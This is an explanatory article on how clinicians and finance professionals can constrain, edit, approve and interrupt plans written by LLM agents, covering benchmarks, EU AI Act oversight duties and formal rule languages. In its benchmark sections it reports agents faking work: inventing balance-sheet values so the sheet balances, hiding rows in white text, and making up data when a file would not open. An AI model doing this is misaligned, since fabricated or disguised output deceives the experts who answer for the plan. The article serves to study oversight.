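# How experts in medicine and finance can control plans written by large language models

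## What does it mean to control a plan written by a language model?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text in reply to a written request. Most people know LLMs as chatbots that answer questions, but the same models also draft plans, such as the steps of a patient's treatment, a run of payments to suppliers, or a series of trades. A domain expert, such as a physician, pharmacist, accountant or portfolio manager, is responsible for the result even when an LLM drafted the plan. The expert controls the plan if they can decide what comes first in it, what must never happen, and who has to approve it.

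A plan is a set of steps meant to reach a goal, with their order and conditions, written down before the steps are carried out. Computer scientists built programs that write plans long before LLMs, in a field called automated planning. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *U-Define* that these older programs guarantee correct plans but require a specialised language and a detailed description of the domain, which puts them out of reach of most users. LLMs accept ordinary English but don't guarantee that their plans are correct.

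An LLM planner is a language model that writes or revises a plan. An LLM agent also carries out steps by calling software tools, for example to look up a record, send a message or place an order. A planner's bad plan does no harm until a person acts on it, but an agent can act on its own bad plan.

A hospital discharge makes a convenient example. The one below is invented, and real discharges involve more. An LLM drafts five steps for a patient who is going home:

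1. Compare the medicines she took at home with those the ward started or stopped, and write a single list.
2. Send prescriptions for the medicines on the list to her pharmacy.
3. Ask the hospital pharmacist to check the list.
4. Book a blood test and a clinic visit within seven days.
5. Give her written instructions and release the bed.

### How a plan differs from a single answer

Unlike an error in a single answer, an error in a plan can spread, because later steps use the results of earlier ones. Suppose the ward stopped a patient's diuretic, a drug that makes the body shed water, because her kidneys weren't coping, but step 1 leaves it on her medication list. Step 2 then orders the drug, and step 5 includes it in her instructions. Both steps follow correctly from the list, so a reader who checks them one at a time finds nothing wrong.

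The effect appears in records of agents at work. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science. In the first two fields, every step was labeled correct or incorrect. In software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Some of that increase probably reflects hard tasks, on which an agent would make many errors anyway, and none of the tasks was medical or financial. In 84.1% of the failures in those two fields, the last step looked correct on its own.

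Failures often begin in planning. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for tracing failures in multi-agent systems, found that in systems with a hand-built design, the decisive errors clustered in the early steps, close to the initial division of the task. They were spread out in a system that assembled a new team of agents for each task. Early errors can also be hard to trace. For Magentic-One, one of the hand-built systems, automated methods identified the right step for 8% of early failures and 52% of late ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives rough estimates of how long errors take to surface. In one set of logged failures, a fabricated fact led to a visible symptom after a median of 5 steps. A misread observation, like the error with the diuretic, took a median of 8.5 steps, though that figure comes from only ten cases.

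### Four points at which an expert can act

The expert can state rules before the model plans, edit the draft, approve it, or step in while an agent carries it out.

A rule, or constraint, is a condition that a plan must or should meet. A plan that violates a hard constraint is unacceptable. A soft constraint is a preference, so a plan can violate it and still be acceptable. Lee and colleagues give the example of a manager's shift schedule, where limiting each worker to one shift at a time is a hard constraint and giving them two consecutive days off is a soft one. For the discharge, the physician might set two hard constraints: the pharmacist checks the list before any prescription goes out, and the list includes no drug that the ward stopped. She might add a soft constraint that appointments fall in the morning, when the patient's daughter can drive. The draft violates the first hard constraint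 because step 2 comes before step 3.

Rules are useful because they apply to every plan, including those that nobody reads closely, but something has to enforce them. Lee and colleagues point out that a model may not follow the instructions in its prompt, so a hard constraint that exists only in the prompt works more like a soft one. To enforce a rule, the finished draft has to be checked separately, and software usually needs the rule in a formal notation to do this. Even then, a rule doesn't catch errors that no one foresaw, and it can miss others when the data are wrong or incomplete. For example, if nobody recorded that the ward stopped the diuretic, a medication list that still includes it will pass the check.

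Editing lets the expert add what she knows about this patient and could not have written as a general rule. In Magentic-UI, a research prototype from Microsoft, the plan is a list of plain-language steps, each with a title, some details and the name of the software agent that will do it (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, *Magentic-UI*, 2025). A plan written as a computer program would be more flexible, but harder for users to understand. The user rewrites steps directly or asks for changes in a message, and nothing runs until she accepts the plan. Editing at this stage is useful mainly because it saves time, since a run can take minutes to hours and a misunderstanding is quicker to fix before it starts. In the discharge plan, the physician swaps steps 2 and 3 and changes "clinic visit" to "kidney clinic visit".

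The level of detail in a plan also matters. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) built an agent that turned each main step of a plan into exactly one action, so a step that contained two actions could lose one of them. They therefore gave users buttons to split steps as well as add, delete and reword them. Step 5 of the discharge plan contains two actions, so an agent of that design might release the bed and never produce the instructions.

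Someone editing a plan cannot edit the content that its steps will produce later. "Write a single list" is a good instruction whether or not the diuretic ends up on the list. People can also make a sound plan worse by editing it, as happened in some of the tasks that He and colleagues set.

Approval lets an expert accept or reject either the whole plan or a single action that is about to happen. For the discharge, approving single actions is more useful, because the physician first sees that one of the prescriptions is for the diuretic when they are ready to send. She can stop it then, but only if the plan pauses before sending, and refusing the prescription does not correct the list.

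Much depends on what makes the system pause for the user's approval. In Magentic-UI, developers mark each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs approval and scrolling a page never does. For the middle group, such as clicking a button, a second language model decides whether to ask. This is a sensible compromise, but it relies partly on one language model to restrain another. Simpler filters do poorly. In a safety audit of their runs, Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions, three-quarters of them irreversible, and a search for telltale text patterns missed 77% of the 65. Users may also approve actions without checking them. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) lists "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open problems of any design in which the user mainly approves.

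Stepping in covers everything the expert does once the agent is running. In Magentic-UI, she can pause the run, change the remaining steps, or take over the browser and do a step herself. She can respond to events that no draft could have included only at this stage. For example, if the kidney clinic has no place for three weeks and the agent starts to book the later date, the physician can pause it and call the clinic. But she can do this only if she is watching or the agent prompts her. Mozannar and colleagues set their system to interrupt the user as little as possible, and to request help only after the other agents have failed. Pausing also doesn't undo completed steps, so if the pharmacy has already handed over the diuretic, someone has to reach the patient.

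### The supervised level in medicine

Developers choose which of these four points a user gets. Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's autonomy, meaning how far its design lets it operate without the user, is separate from how capable it is. They name five roles for the user. An operator does the long-term planning and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator edits the plan and can take over the work. A consultant comments and asks for changes but may have no way to take over. An approver signs off on consequential actions and supplies things like passwords. An observer has activity logs and an off-switch.

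The survey *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) defines four levels for medical systems. At L0 a system explains medical concepts without giving advice, at L1 it extracts and combines information from records, and at L2 it makes recommendations for a particular patient. At L3, the supervised level, an agent plans, calls tools, and drafts orders, messages and referrals, which it places in a queue. A clinician reviews, modifies and signs them before anything takes effect.

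The discharge example shows the difference between L2 and L3. An L2 system would write "stop the diuretic" and leave the physician to enter the orders, which adds to her workload and risks copying errors. An L3 agent drafts the prescriptions, the note to the pharmacist and the booking request, and holds them for her approval. This saves typing, but she now has to read the queued orders themselves because, as Ye and colleagues note, an agent can plan correctly and still issue the wrong call to the records system, or the right call with malformed values. They also ask for a log of the data the agent used, the tools it called and the person who approved the action, so that others can reconstruct a failure.

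Level numbers do not carry over from one scale to another. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) assigns Level 2 to an agent whose work the clinician reviews and can override, and Level 3 to nearly independent operation, which according to the survey no current system fully achieves. *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 5 and also puts human confirmation at Level 2. To interpret a claim that a product is "level 3", a reader needs to know which scale is being used and who signs off on the product's plans.

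Clinical practice seems to be at or below the supervised level. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026), an interview study about healthcare agents, describes them as tightly bounded assistance, with judgment and intervention left to people. One participant said, "we don't like autonomy here." Research on agents that plan treatment is also limited. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (Vatsal, Dubey and Singh, 2026) reviewed 49 studies of LLM agents from October 2023 to June 2025 and judged that about 59% did not implement treatment planning and prescription at all. Newer systems may differ.

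### Trust, reliance and calibrated trust

A physician's signature on a plan protects the patient only if the physician can tell a good plan from a bad one. Trust is a person's attitude that the system will do the task correctly. Reliance is whether the person accepts, changes or rejects the output. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) argues that trust influences reliance, especially when a system is too complex for its users to understand completely. But trust doesn't fully determine reliance. A physician who doubts a plan may sign it because the next patient is waiting, and one who trusts it may redo it anyway because she will be held responsible for it.

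A user's trust is calibrated when she trusts correct plans and distrusts incorrect ones.

| | The user trusts the plan | The user does not trust the plan |
|---|---|---|
| **The plan is good** | Calibrated: sound work goes ahead | Miscalibrated: she discards or redoes sound work |
| **The plan is bad** | Miscalibrated: the error may go through | Calibrated: she has reason to correct or reject it |

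He and colleagues turned this table into a measure for an experiment in which 248 people worked with an agent running on GPT-3.5-turbo. They asked participants whether they trusted that executing the plan would give a correct outcome. A yes counted as calibrated if the plan scored 5 out of 5, and a no if it scored lower. This standard is strict because a plan with a single wrong detail counts as bad.

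The level of trust alone is a poor guide, because more trust is an improvement only when the plans are good. Suppose a physician reviews ten discharge plans, six good and four bad. If she trusts all ten, her trust is calibrated in six cases. If she learns to spot the bad plans and trusts only the other six, her trust falls from 100% to 60% while her calibration rises from 60% to 100%. A tool that made her trust every plan again would raise her trust score but put four patients at risk.

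Calibrated trust does not guarantee good reliance either. People over-rely on a model when they accept output that is wrong or worse than their own work, and under-rely on it when they reject output that is better. A physician who rightly distrusts the discharge plan still over-relies on it if they fail to find the diuretic on the list and take it off.

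## Why do medicine and finance need precise control over plans?

A physician who can read a discharge plan and refuse to sign it already has some control over it. She may also need to set the order of its steps or forbid some of them in advance, depending on what the steps do, what the law expects of her, and how well the model follows instructions. Of the three, the law gives the weakest reason for this more precise control.

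### Irreversible steps, order and local rules

Many mistakes in a plan waste only the time it takes to fix them. If the discharge plan books the wrong clinic, someone can call and rebook. Other steps can't be undone. A patient can't return a dose she has swallowed, and a fund that sells the wrong shares can buy them back only at the new price.

This is a much stronger reason to control the irreversible steps tightly than to control the rest. An error in a company valuation can be corrected until someone makes an offer based on it. An expert who had to approve every line of the valuation spreadsheet would lose most of the time the model saved her.

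The order of steps matters most when one step is a check on another. In another invented example, a firm's weekly payment plan is to collect the invoices, match each one to an order and a delivery, phone any supplier whose bank details have changed, get the finance manager's approval, and release the money. If the phone call comes after the money is released, the plan includes the same steps but no longer protects the firm from a forged change of bank details.

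Five steps can go in 120 different orders. A rule that the phone call comes before the release excludes half of them. A stricter rule, that the call comes before the approval and the approval before the release, leaves 20. Some of those 20 still make no sense, such as matching the invoices before collecting them, but a model is unlikely to propose that. The accountant only has to state the few orderings that matter and that a model might get wrong.

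Professional work also depends on local rules, which differ between hospitals and between firms. A single rule, such as which discount rate to use, can greatly change a company's valuation. In the simplest method, a company that will produce cash C next year, growing at a rate g every year after that, is worth C / (r − g), where r is the discount rate, the yearly return that an investor demands for the risk. If C is $100 million and g is 2%, the company is worth about $1.67 billion at a discount rate of 8% and $1.43 billion at 9%. In real deals, too, an error of one percentage point in the discount rate can shift a valuation by hundreds of millions of dollars (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026, *FrontierFinance*).

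Suppose a firm's investment committee has fixed the rate at 9%, but the analyst forgets to put this in the prompt. If the model picks 8%, its reasoning may be sound, but the rate is wrong for this firm. None of the benchmarks discussed below measures how often experts leave out such rules.

### What European law asks of the overseer

Experts are responsible for their plans, and the European Union's AI Act also sets requirements for the software and for the organisations that use it. Regulators in the United States and Britain set their own rules.

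Article 14 of the Act deals with human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
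- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output without enough checking
- interpret the output correctly
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

Another article requires the organisation that uses the system to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

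Article 14 covers two of the four ways to act on a plan, approving it and stepping in. It does not entitle an expert to set rules before the model plans or to edit the draft. A developer could still offer these features as oversight measures, because the article leaves the choice of measures open. But a discharge-planning tool with readable output, a way to reject it and a stop button would probably comply without them.

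Whether an agent can be stopped safely depends on how its plan is built. The discharge plan originally sent the prescriptions before the pharmacist's check. If the physician stops the agent between those two steps, the pharmacy is left with unchecked prescriptions. With the steps swapped, she could stop it at the same point without harm. Although the article never mentions plans, a developer who takes the safe stop seriously has a practical reason to control the order of steps.

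Article 14 does contain one rule about the order of actions, which applies only to systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. Nobody may act on such a system's identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This resembles the separation of duties in a payment run, where one person prepares a payment and another approves it, but the rule does not cover payments or prescriptions.

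None of these duties is in force yet. They would have applied from 2 August 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, but an amending law postponed them that summer. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, duties for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act now start on 2 December 2027, and duties for AI inside the regulated products that Annex I covers start on 2 August 2028.

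Medical devices belong to the later group. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) describes how the trade association lobbied for a single route through existing medical device law, but lawmakers exempted industrial AI and not medical technology. The law firm Taylor Wessing also considers medical technology's inclusion settled. Software that drafts treatment for a particular patient may well count as a medical device, while software that only books appointments probably doesn't.

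Annex III lists few uses in finance. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* describes the part on essential services, which covers credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance. The list does not include supplier payments or share trading.

| Use of AI | High-risk under the AI Act? | Duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices with AI | Generally yes | 2 August 2028 |
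| Deciding, for a public authority, who is eligible for a healthcare service | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Scoring a person's creditworthiness | Yes, except to detect fraud | 2 December 2027 |
| Assessing risk and setting prices for a person's life or health insurance | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Paying suppliers or trading shares | Not among the listed financial uses | No date |

Small differences in a system's purpose can change whether it is high-risk. For example, the European Commission says software that helps public authorities invite people to preventive screening is high-risk if it evaluates whether a person is eligible, but may not be if it only identifies people who may need preventive care. Draft guidelines from the Commission would also classify some general-purpose assistants as high-risk. The law firm William Fry explains that a system with a broad purpose is high-risk as a whole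 if that purpose includes one high-risk use. An agent that schedules payments and also scores loan applicants would then need human oversight for both jobs.

From 2028, the Act gives clinicians the power to review and refuse plans, but it has no provisions specific to the plans of many finance professionals. The power to refuse may not be enough in either field, because experts can override only the errors they notice.

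### What one extra sentence does to a plan

If models reliably followed their prompts, an expert could control a plan by putting her rules in the prompt. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether they do, using a benchmark called CoPE that builds on two old planning puzzles. In BlocksWorld, a robot arm rearranges stacks of blocks on a table. In CoinCollector, a player walks through the rooms of a house to find a coin.

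The researchers wrote 100 constraints by hand for each puzzle, averaging about 16 words, and paired each constraint with a suitable problem. Some constraints changed the starting position, some changed the goal, and others restricted the actions or the situations that could arise along the way. Software then checked whether each plan was valid.

In one of their examples, an arm must reverse a stack that has a red block on top of a blue one, with a yellow block beside it. Without a constraint, this takes four actions: lift the red block off, put it down, pick up the blue block, and place it on the red one. The constraint requires the arm to move the yellow block immediately after the red one. A correct plan then needs six actions, because the arm must also pick up the yellow block and put it down before it picks up the blue one.

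The table gives the percentage of valid plans when a model wrote the plan directly and had one attempt. DeepSeek-V3.2 appears twice because the researchers ran it with and without its thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering.

| Model | BlocksWorld, no constraint | BlocksWorld, one constraint | CoinCollector, no constraint | CoinCollector, one constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
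| Gemini-3-Flash | 98 | 59 | 93 | 57 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91 | 54 | 89 | 49 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 92 | 48 | 84 | 48 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, not thinking | 47 | 8 | 76 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69 | 27 | 80 | 38 |
| Qwen3-32B | 61 | 28 | 96 | 52 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3 | 2 | 79 | 36 |

One sentence cut most of the scores roughly in half. Gemini-3-Flash, the strongest model, went from near-perfect on each puzzle to wrong about four times in ten.

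Not all of these failures come from ignoring the constraint, and the figures don't show how many do. A constraint usually makes a puzzle harder, so a model can take it into account and still fail. Some of the plans broke the constraint, but others broke the puzzle's original rules or included moves that didn't exist. A few puzzles also had no solution once the constraint was added, which may have lowered the scores of models that write a plan regardless. An expert would still have to reject all of these failed plans.

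Huang and colleagues also tried a less direct method, in which the model translates the problem into a formal planning language and conventional software works out the plan. In the best version, the model translates the problem without the constraint, then adds the constraint, and gets up to three tries to fix errors the software reports. With Gemini-3-Flash, this raised the score under constraints in BlocksWorld from 59% to 76% but made no difference in CoinCollector. The software finds a correct plan for the problem it receives, but the model can still mistranslate the constraint.

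Two harder versions of BlocksWorld are relevant to professional work. In one, every problem has 50 blocks, and adding a constraint cut the better DeepSeek models' scores by more than half. In the other, nonsense words replace all the names. Direct planning did badly on it even without constraints, which suggests that models had partly memorised the familiar puzzle. The translation method worked with the nonsense words, but its score fell by two-thirds or more when the researchers added a constraint. A hospital's own procedures are also unfamiliar to a model, though they are written in ordinary words.

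CoPE uses toy problems, as its developers acknowledge, and never combines several constraints in one problem, whereas a real hospital discharge or payment run involves many at once. Newer models are already in use and may well do better. But the results show that adding a rule to the prompt was not enough to control models that could solve the same puzzle almost perfectly without it.

### How agents perform on finance tasks

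FrontierFinance is much closer to real work. Krumdick and colleagues developed 25 tasks with finance professionals, each of which requires building a complete forecasting spreadsheet from public documents. In one task, the agent works for a private equity firm that is considering buying the games company Electronic Arts. The agent has to forecast the company's results, schedule repayment of the debt that funds the purchase, calculate the investors' return, and write a memo.

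Experts graded ten of the tasks against detailed scoring guides. Human professionals averaged 77.2%, compared with 70.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 61.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The professionals took an average of 18.3 hours per task, while the agents took less than one hour.

The gap in average scores understates both how well the agents can do and how badly they can fail. GPT-5.4 outscored the human on three of the ten tasks, but its scores ranged from 49% to 81% and Opus 4.6's from 35% to 76%, while no human score was below 67%. The graders judged that starting again would be quicker than correcting the spreadsheet for one of the ten human spreadsheets, two of GPT-5.4's and six of Opus 4.6's.

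The agents were good at finding and summarising information. They were worse at following instructions, and often met some requirements but left out others. They typed fixed numbers where formulas belonged, so the spreadsheet looked finished but couldn't be updated. One agent built about 88 hidden rows in white text instead of using a standard spreadsheet feature.

A company's assets must equal its liabilities plus its owners' equity, and the scoring guides check for this. In several cases, the agents satisfied the rule by inserting implausible, invented values into the balance sheet. This was worse than leaving the two sides unequal, because an analyst would at least have seen that something was wrong. A rule about the outcome ("the balance sheet must balance") may therefore need a second rule about the method ("every figure must come from a filing or a formula").

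Ten tasks is a small sample, and both models now have successors. Krumdick and colleagues also deliberately used a simple set-up, so the same models might have done better in a more elaborate system. They used a language model to grade all 25 tasks, and it gave GPT-5.4 an average of 87.5%. But it consistently graded the agents more generously than the experts did, so the expert grades are more reliable.

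*Benchmarking LLM Agents in Wealth-Management Workflows* (Milsom, 2025), a master's dissertation, describes a smaller benchmark that tests the effect of giving an agent more detailed instructions. The agent, which ran on GPT-4o, worked in a simulated office with a client database, a document store, a chat program and a task tracker. Milsom wrote two versions of each of twelve tasks, such as projecting a client's pension or calculating gains on share sales. The short version described the result, and the long version also specified details such as the data source, the method, and the output file's columns and location.

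One task was to compare a trust's beneficiaries in the client database with those in the trust deed. The long version gave five steps, added a column for the difference between the two records, and required consistently listing either every beneficiary or only the mismatches. A wealth manager would have a preference between these two options that couldn't be found in the files.

With the long versions, the agent passed 34 of 49 checkpoints instead of 24, and completed four tasks instead of two. The average cost per task fell slightly, from $0.137 to $0.124, partly because the agent searched less. The gains came from tasks that were mainly calculation. On tasks that required the agent to send messages or arrange meetings, it scored about 35% with either version.

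The experiment shows that the same model can do noticeably better when an expert specifies more, but it can't separate the value of stating a firm's preferences from the value of saying where the files are. The long versions also told the agent where to find the files, often in a local copy, and Milsom attributes much of the gain to that. When the agent couldn't open a file, it sometimes invented the data and carried on, and clear directions to the real file fixed that problem. GPT-4o is also several generations old, and twelve tasks are too few for a precise estimate.

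### Would better models make rules unnecessary?

Models are improving quickly, so the evidence above may not apply to the next ones. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February, said that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. It also said that agents still struggled to recover from basic errors in longer workflows. In CoPE, better models produced more valid plans both with and without constraints. Perhaps a good enough model would read the hospital's policies, work out what the physician wants, and ask her when it isn't sure. Somebody also has to write rules and keep them up to date, and two rules can conflict.

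Later models will probably need fewer rules that make up for incompetence, just as an experienced accountant doesn't need to be told not to invent figures. They will probably also need fewer reminders of the professional conventions that the agents broke in FrontierFinance, because those conventions are common across the industry and a model can learn them from public examples.

House rules are different because they are facts about a single organisation, which a model can't work out through skill alone. In the Electronic Arts task, for example, the agent must use the assumptions in the prompt if they conflict with the company's public filings. Another firm could reasonably require the filings instead. If both firms send the same request without stating their rule, and the two sources conflict, no single spreadsheet can be right for both firms, however capable the model. If half of all firms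 follow each rule, a model that has to guess will be right half the time.

Sometimes, though, a cautious plan satisfies every rule that a firm is likely to have. If one firm requires a manager's approval for payments above €10,000 and another for payments above €50,000, a plan that sends every payment for approval is acceptable to both, although it wastes the manager's time. An agent with access to company documents can also look up a written rule, and a model that notices the ambiguity can ask. Better models will probably do all of this more often. Experts may then write fewer rules into each prompt, but somebody at the firm still has to state every rule that a model looks up or asks about.

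The argument about unstated rules rests more on logic than on experiments. CoPE puts every constraint in the prompt, so it tests whether models can apply a rule, not whether they can guess one. Milsom's longer instructions did supply missing preferences, but they also added much else and were tested on only one, older model. None of these benchmarks withholds a house rule from a series of increasingly capable models to see how often each one guesses the rule, looks it up or asks. They also don't include medical plans, so the case for medicine depends on the assumption that hospitals, like firms, have their own rules.

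Users would still have to oversee a more capable model. Article 14 sets oversight requirements according to a system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. Organisations tend to give better models more autonomy, which can increase the oversight required. An accurate agent that sends its own prescriptions could need stricter oversight than a mediocre one that only drafts them.

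## Which rules would a clinician or a finance professional need to impose?

Most rules that a hospital or firm would need to state fall into a few types, such as "this before that", "never this" or "no more than this amount". An expert can go through the types and ask whether the plan needs a rule of each, which is easier than recalling every rule unprompted. Each type also has a formula or calculation that software can check, and writing a rule in that form settles cases that words such as "before" leave ambiguous.

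### How to write a rule as a formula

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for stating what must hold always, eventually or until something else happens. It treats a plan as a list of steps, and adds four symbols to "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if, then" (→):

- F a, for "future": step a happens now or later.
- G p, for "globally": p is true now and at every later step.
- X a, for "next": a happens at the very next step.
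- p U a, for "until": a happens now or later, and p is true at every step before that.

In the weekly payment plan described earlier, before the firm releases the money, someone phones any supplier whose bank details have changed. As a formula, this is ¬release U phone. The formula is true if the steps are collect, match, phone, approve, release, because nobody releases money in the two steps before the call, and it is false if the release comes before the call.

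But the formula is also false for a plan with no call and no release, because U requires the call to happen at some point. A plan that pays nobody does no harm, so the rule should be (¬release U phone) ∨ G ¬release, which means that either the call happens and no payment is released before it, or no payment is released at all.

### A catalogue of rules

This order rule is one of the templates in Declare, a language that describes an organisation's work with rules instead of a fixed flowchart. According to *Exploring Business Process Deviance with Sequential and Declarative Patterns* (2021), Declare suits loosely structured work, where people rather than the software decide what to do next. Each template has an LTL formula and a symbol for diagrams. *Time to Reason* (2026) lists eight templates with their plain meanings.

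Declare's basic templates cover whether steps occur and in what order. The table adds rules that need numbers, times or names. In the table, t(a) is the time of step a, and who(a) is the person who does it. The examples are illustrations and don't come from any one hospital or firm.

| Type of rule | Formula or calculation | In medicine | In finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order: no b before a | (¬b U a) ∨ G ¬b | The pharmacist checks the list before prescriptions go out | Someone phones the supplier before the money goes out |
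| Follow-up: b after every a | G(a → F b) | A clinician reads the result of every blood test | A ledger entry follows every payment |
| Exclusion: never a | G ¬a | No penicillin for a patient with a severe allergy to it | No trade in a company on the restricted list |
| Exclusion: not both a and b | F a → ¬F b | Not both a nitrate and sildenafil | Not both a card payment and a bank transfer for one invoice |
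| Required step | F a | The patient gets written instructions | The client gets a risk disclosure |
| Count: at most one a | ¬F(a ∧ X F a) | One loading dose | One payment per invoice |
| Numeric limit | total ≤ limit | At most 4 g of paracetamol in a day | No shareholding above 5% of the portfolio |
| Deadline | t(b) − t(a) ≤ d | Antibiotic within an hour of recognising septic shock | Payment within 30 days of the invoice |
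| Minimum gap | t(b) − t(a) ≥ d | Six hours between doses | Two days between a change of bank details and a payment |
| Condition | c → rule | If the kidneys are weak, a blood test within a week | If a payment exceeds €10,000, a second approval |
| Who acts | who(a) ≠ who(b) | The prescriber doesn't do the pharmacist's check | The preparer doesn't approve the payment |

A small change in a formula can let through plans that the expert meant to exclude. The order rule, for example, requires an a only before the first b. If a plan reads approve, release, release, release, the single approval satisfies the rule for all three payments. A stricter template, alternate precedence, requires a new a before each b. *Direct Encoding of Declare Constraints in ASP* (2024) defines it as P ∧ G(b → Xw P), where P is the ordinary order rule and Xw means "at the next step, if there is one". *Generating Feasible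 and Plausible Counterfactual Explanations for Outcome Prediction of Business Processes* (2024) gives the same formula with an ordinary "next". Read strictly, that version requires another step after every payment, so it rejects every plan that ends with one.

"Immediately before" has a similar gap. *Time to Reason* defines it as G(X b → a) and describes it as requiring a immediately before every b. But a plan that begins with b still passes, because the formula checks for b only in the next step and so never checks the first. *Direct Encoding of Declare Constraints in ASP* adjusts both templates to match their informal descriptions.

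Whether a formula works also depends on what its words mean. *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025), the system that preceded U-Define, uses the formula G(¬cook U mix) for a recipe in which nobody may cook the meatballs before mixing the ingredients. The extra G repeats the test at every step. This works if "mix" stands for a state that stays true once the ingredients are in the bowl. If it stands for a step that happens once, the correct plan "mix, cook" fails, because at the second step someone is cooking and no mixing remains. An expert can catch such errors by trying each template on a short plan that should pass and another that should fail.

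An empty plan satisfies every order, follow-up and exclusion rule in the table. For example, a discharge plan that orders no blood tests satisfies the rule that a clinician must read the result of every test ordered. Experts therefore have to state required steps separately, including those that seem obvious.

Some rules also allow alternatives. *From Sound Workflow Nets to LTLf Declarative Specifications by Casting Three Spells* (2025) describes Branched Declare, in which a rule can name a set of alternative steps instead of a single step. An accountant could then require that either a phone call or a visit to the supplier come before the payment.

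### Repeated work, and who does it

*Declarative Event-Based Workflow as Distributed Dynamic Condition Response Graphs* (Hildebrandt and Mukkamala, 2011) takes its example from a study of paper records in cancer care at Danish hospitals. A doctor adds a prescription to the record and signs it, and a nurse gives the medicine. The doctor must sign after prescribing and must not sign an empty record. The nurse must give the prescribed medicine, but only after the doctor has signed.

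The fixed sequence "prescribe, sign, give" would be too strict, because a doctor can properly add several prescriptions and sign them together. In LTL, Hildebrandt and Mukkamala write the two rules for the doctor as (F prescribe → (¬sign U prescribe)) ∧ G(prescribe → F sign). If nobody ever prescribes anything, the first half is automatically true, so the formula allows a doctor to sign an empty record. Their second version prevents this by using an operator for the past to require a prescription at some point before every signature.

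They consider LTL too difficult for most end users. Software can translate a diagram into LTL, but later tools then refer to the formula and not to the diagram that the user drew. Their alternative is a Dynamic Condition Response (DCR) graph, which has a box for each event and four kinds of arrow from one event, a, to another, b:

- condition: b can't happen until a has happened
- response: once a happens, b is owed
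- exclude: once a happens, b is unavailable, and the other rules ignore it
- include: once a happens, b is available again.

The software tracks which events have happened, which are still required and which are available. The work can end when no available event is still required. In the hospital's rules, condition arrows run from *prescribe* to *sign* and from *sign* to *give*. Response arrows run from *prescribe* to both *sign* and *give*. The table follows one patient.

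| Event | Still owed | Can the nurse give medicine? |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Nothing | No |
| The doctor prescribes | Sign, give | No, there is no signature |
| The doctor signs | Give | Yes |
| The nurse gives the medicine | Nothing | Yes |
| The doctor prescribes a second medicine | Sign, give | Yes, although nobody has signed for it |

The last row shows the same weakness as the order rule, because a condition arrow checks only whether the doctor has ever signed. The other two arrows can fix this if prescribing excludes "give" and signing includes it again, so that the nurse has to wait for the new signature. However, a new prescription then also stops the nurse from giving an earlier one that the doctor has already signed. Separate boxes for each medicine would avoid that.

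DCR graphs also assign roles to events, so that only a doctor can sign and only a nurse can give medicine. But a role rule doesn't guarantee separation of duties. In a small firm, the finance manager may have both the preparer and approver roles, so a check on roles would let her approve payments she prepared herself. To prevent this, the rule must require that the preparer and approver of a payment be different people.

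LTL can do this for a fixed list of staff, with one "not both" rule for each person and payment, such as "if Ana prepares payment 17, Ana never approves payment 17." Ten employees and 40 payments would need 400 rules. *Conformance Checking Based on Multi-Perspective Declarative Process Models* (2015) extends Declare with data and time, so one rule can cover all 400 cases by stating that a person who has prepared a payment may not later approve it.

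Conditional rules are probably common in difficult medical decisions. In *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), 20 chief physicians set six requirements for the treatment of each of 40 patients. They confirmed 139 of the 240 requirements as acceptable and the other 101 as acceptable only under certain conditions. The physicians wrote these requirements to grade treatment plans, not to constrain the model that drafted the plans. Wang and colleagues also chose cases with unresolved questions, so routine care may need fewer conditions.

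One patient, aged 68, depended on oxygen because of lung disease and may have had a recurrence of cancer. Radiotherapy could control the tumour but also permanently damage the lungs. The system's plan was to give local treatment if tests supported it, and otherwise a lighter, palliative treatment or supportive care. While the answer remained uncertain, the plan kept to the more conservative option and scheduled a reassessment. A rule with only "if yes" and "if no" would leave the team without instructions while it waited for the results.

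### The rules that experts typed into U-Define

The U-Define sessions show which rules professionals write when they can use their own words. Six experts planned a task from their own work and typed in rules for it. Three worked in university administration, one was an accountant for research grants, one supervised construction sites, and one was an interior designer, so the group included no clinicians.

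U-Define translated each hard rule into LTL before checking it. Many of the experts' rules did not fit LTL, a problem that was less common with everyday users. Lee and colleagues give examples but don't report how many rules of each type there were.

| Rule | What it takes to check it |
|---|---|
| "paint the walls before installing the toilet" | LTL |
| "no work may begin before permits are approved" | LTL |
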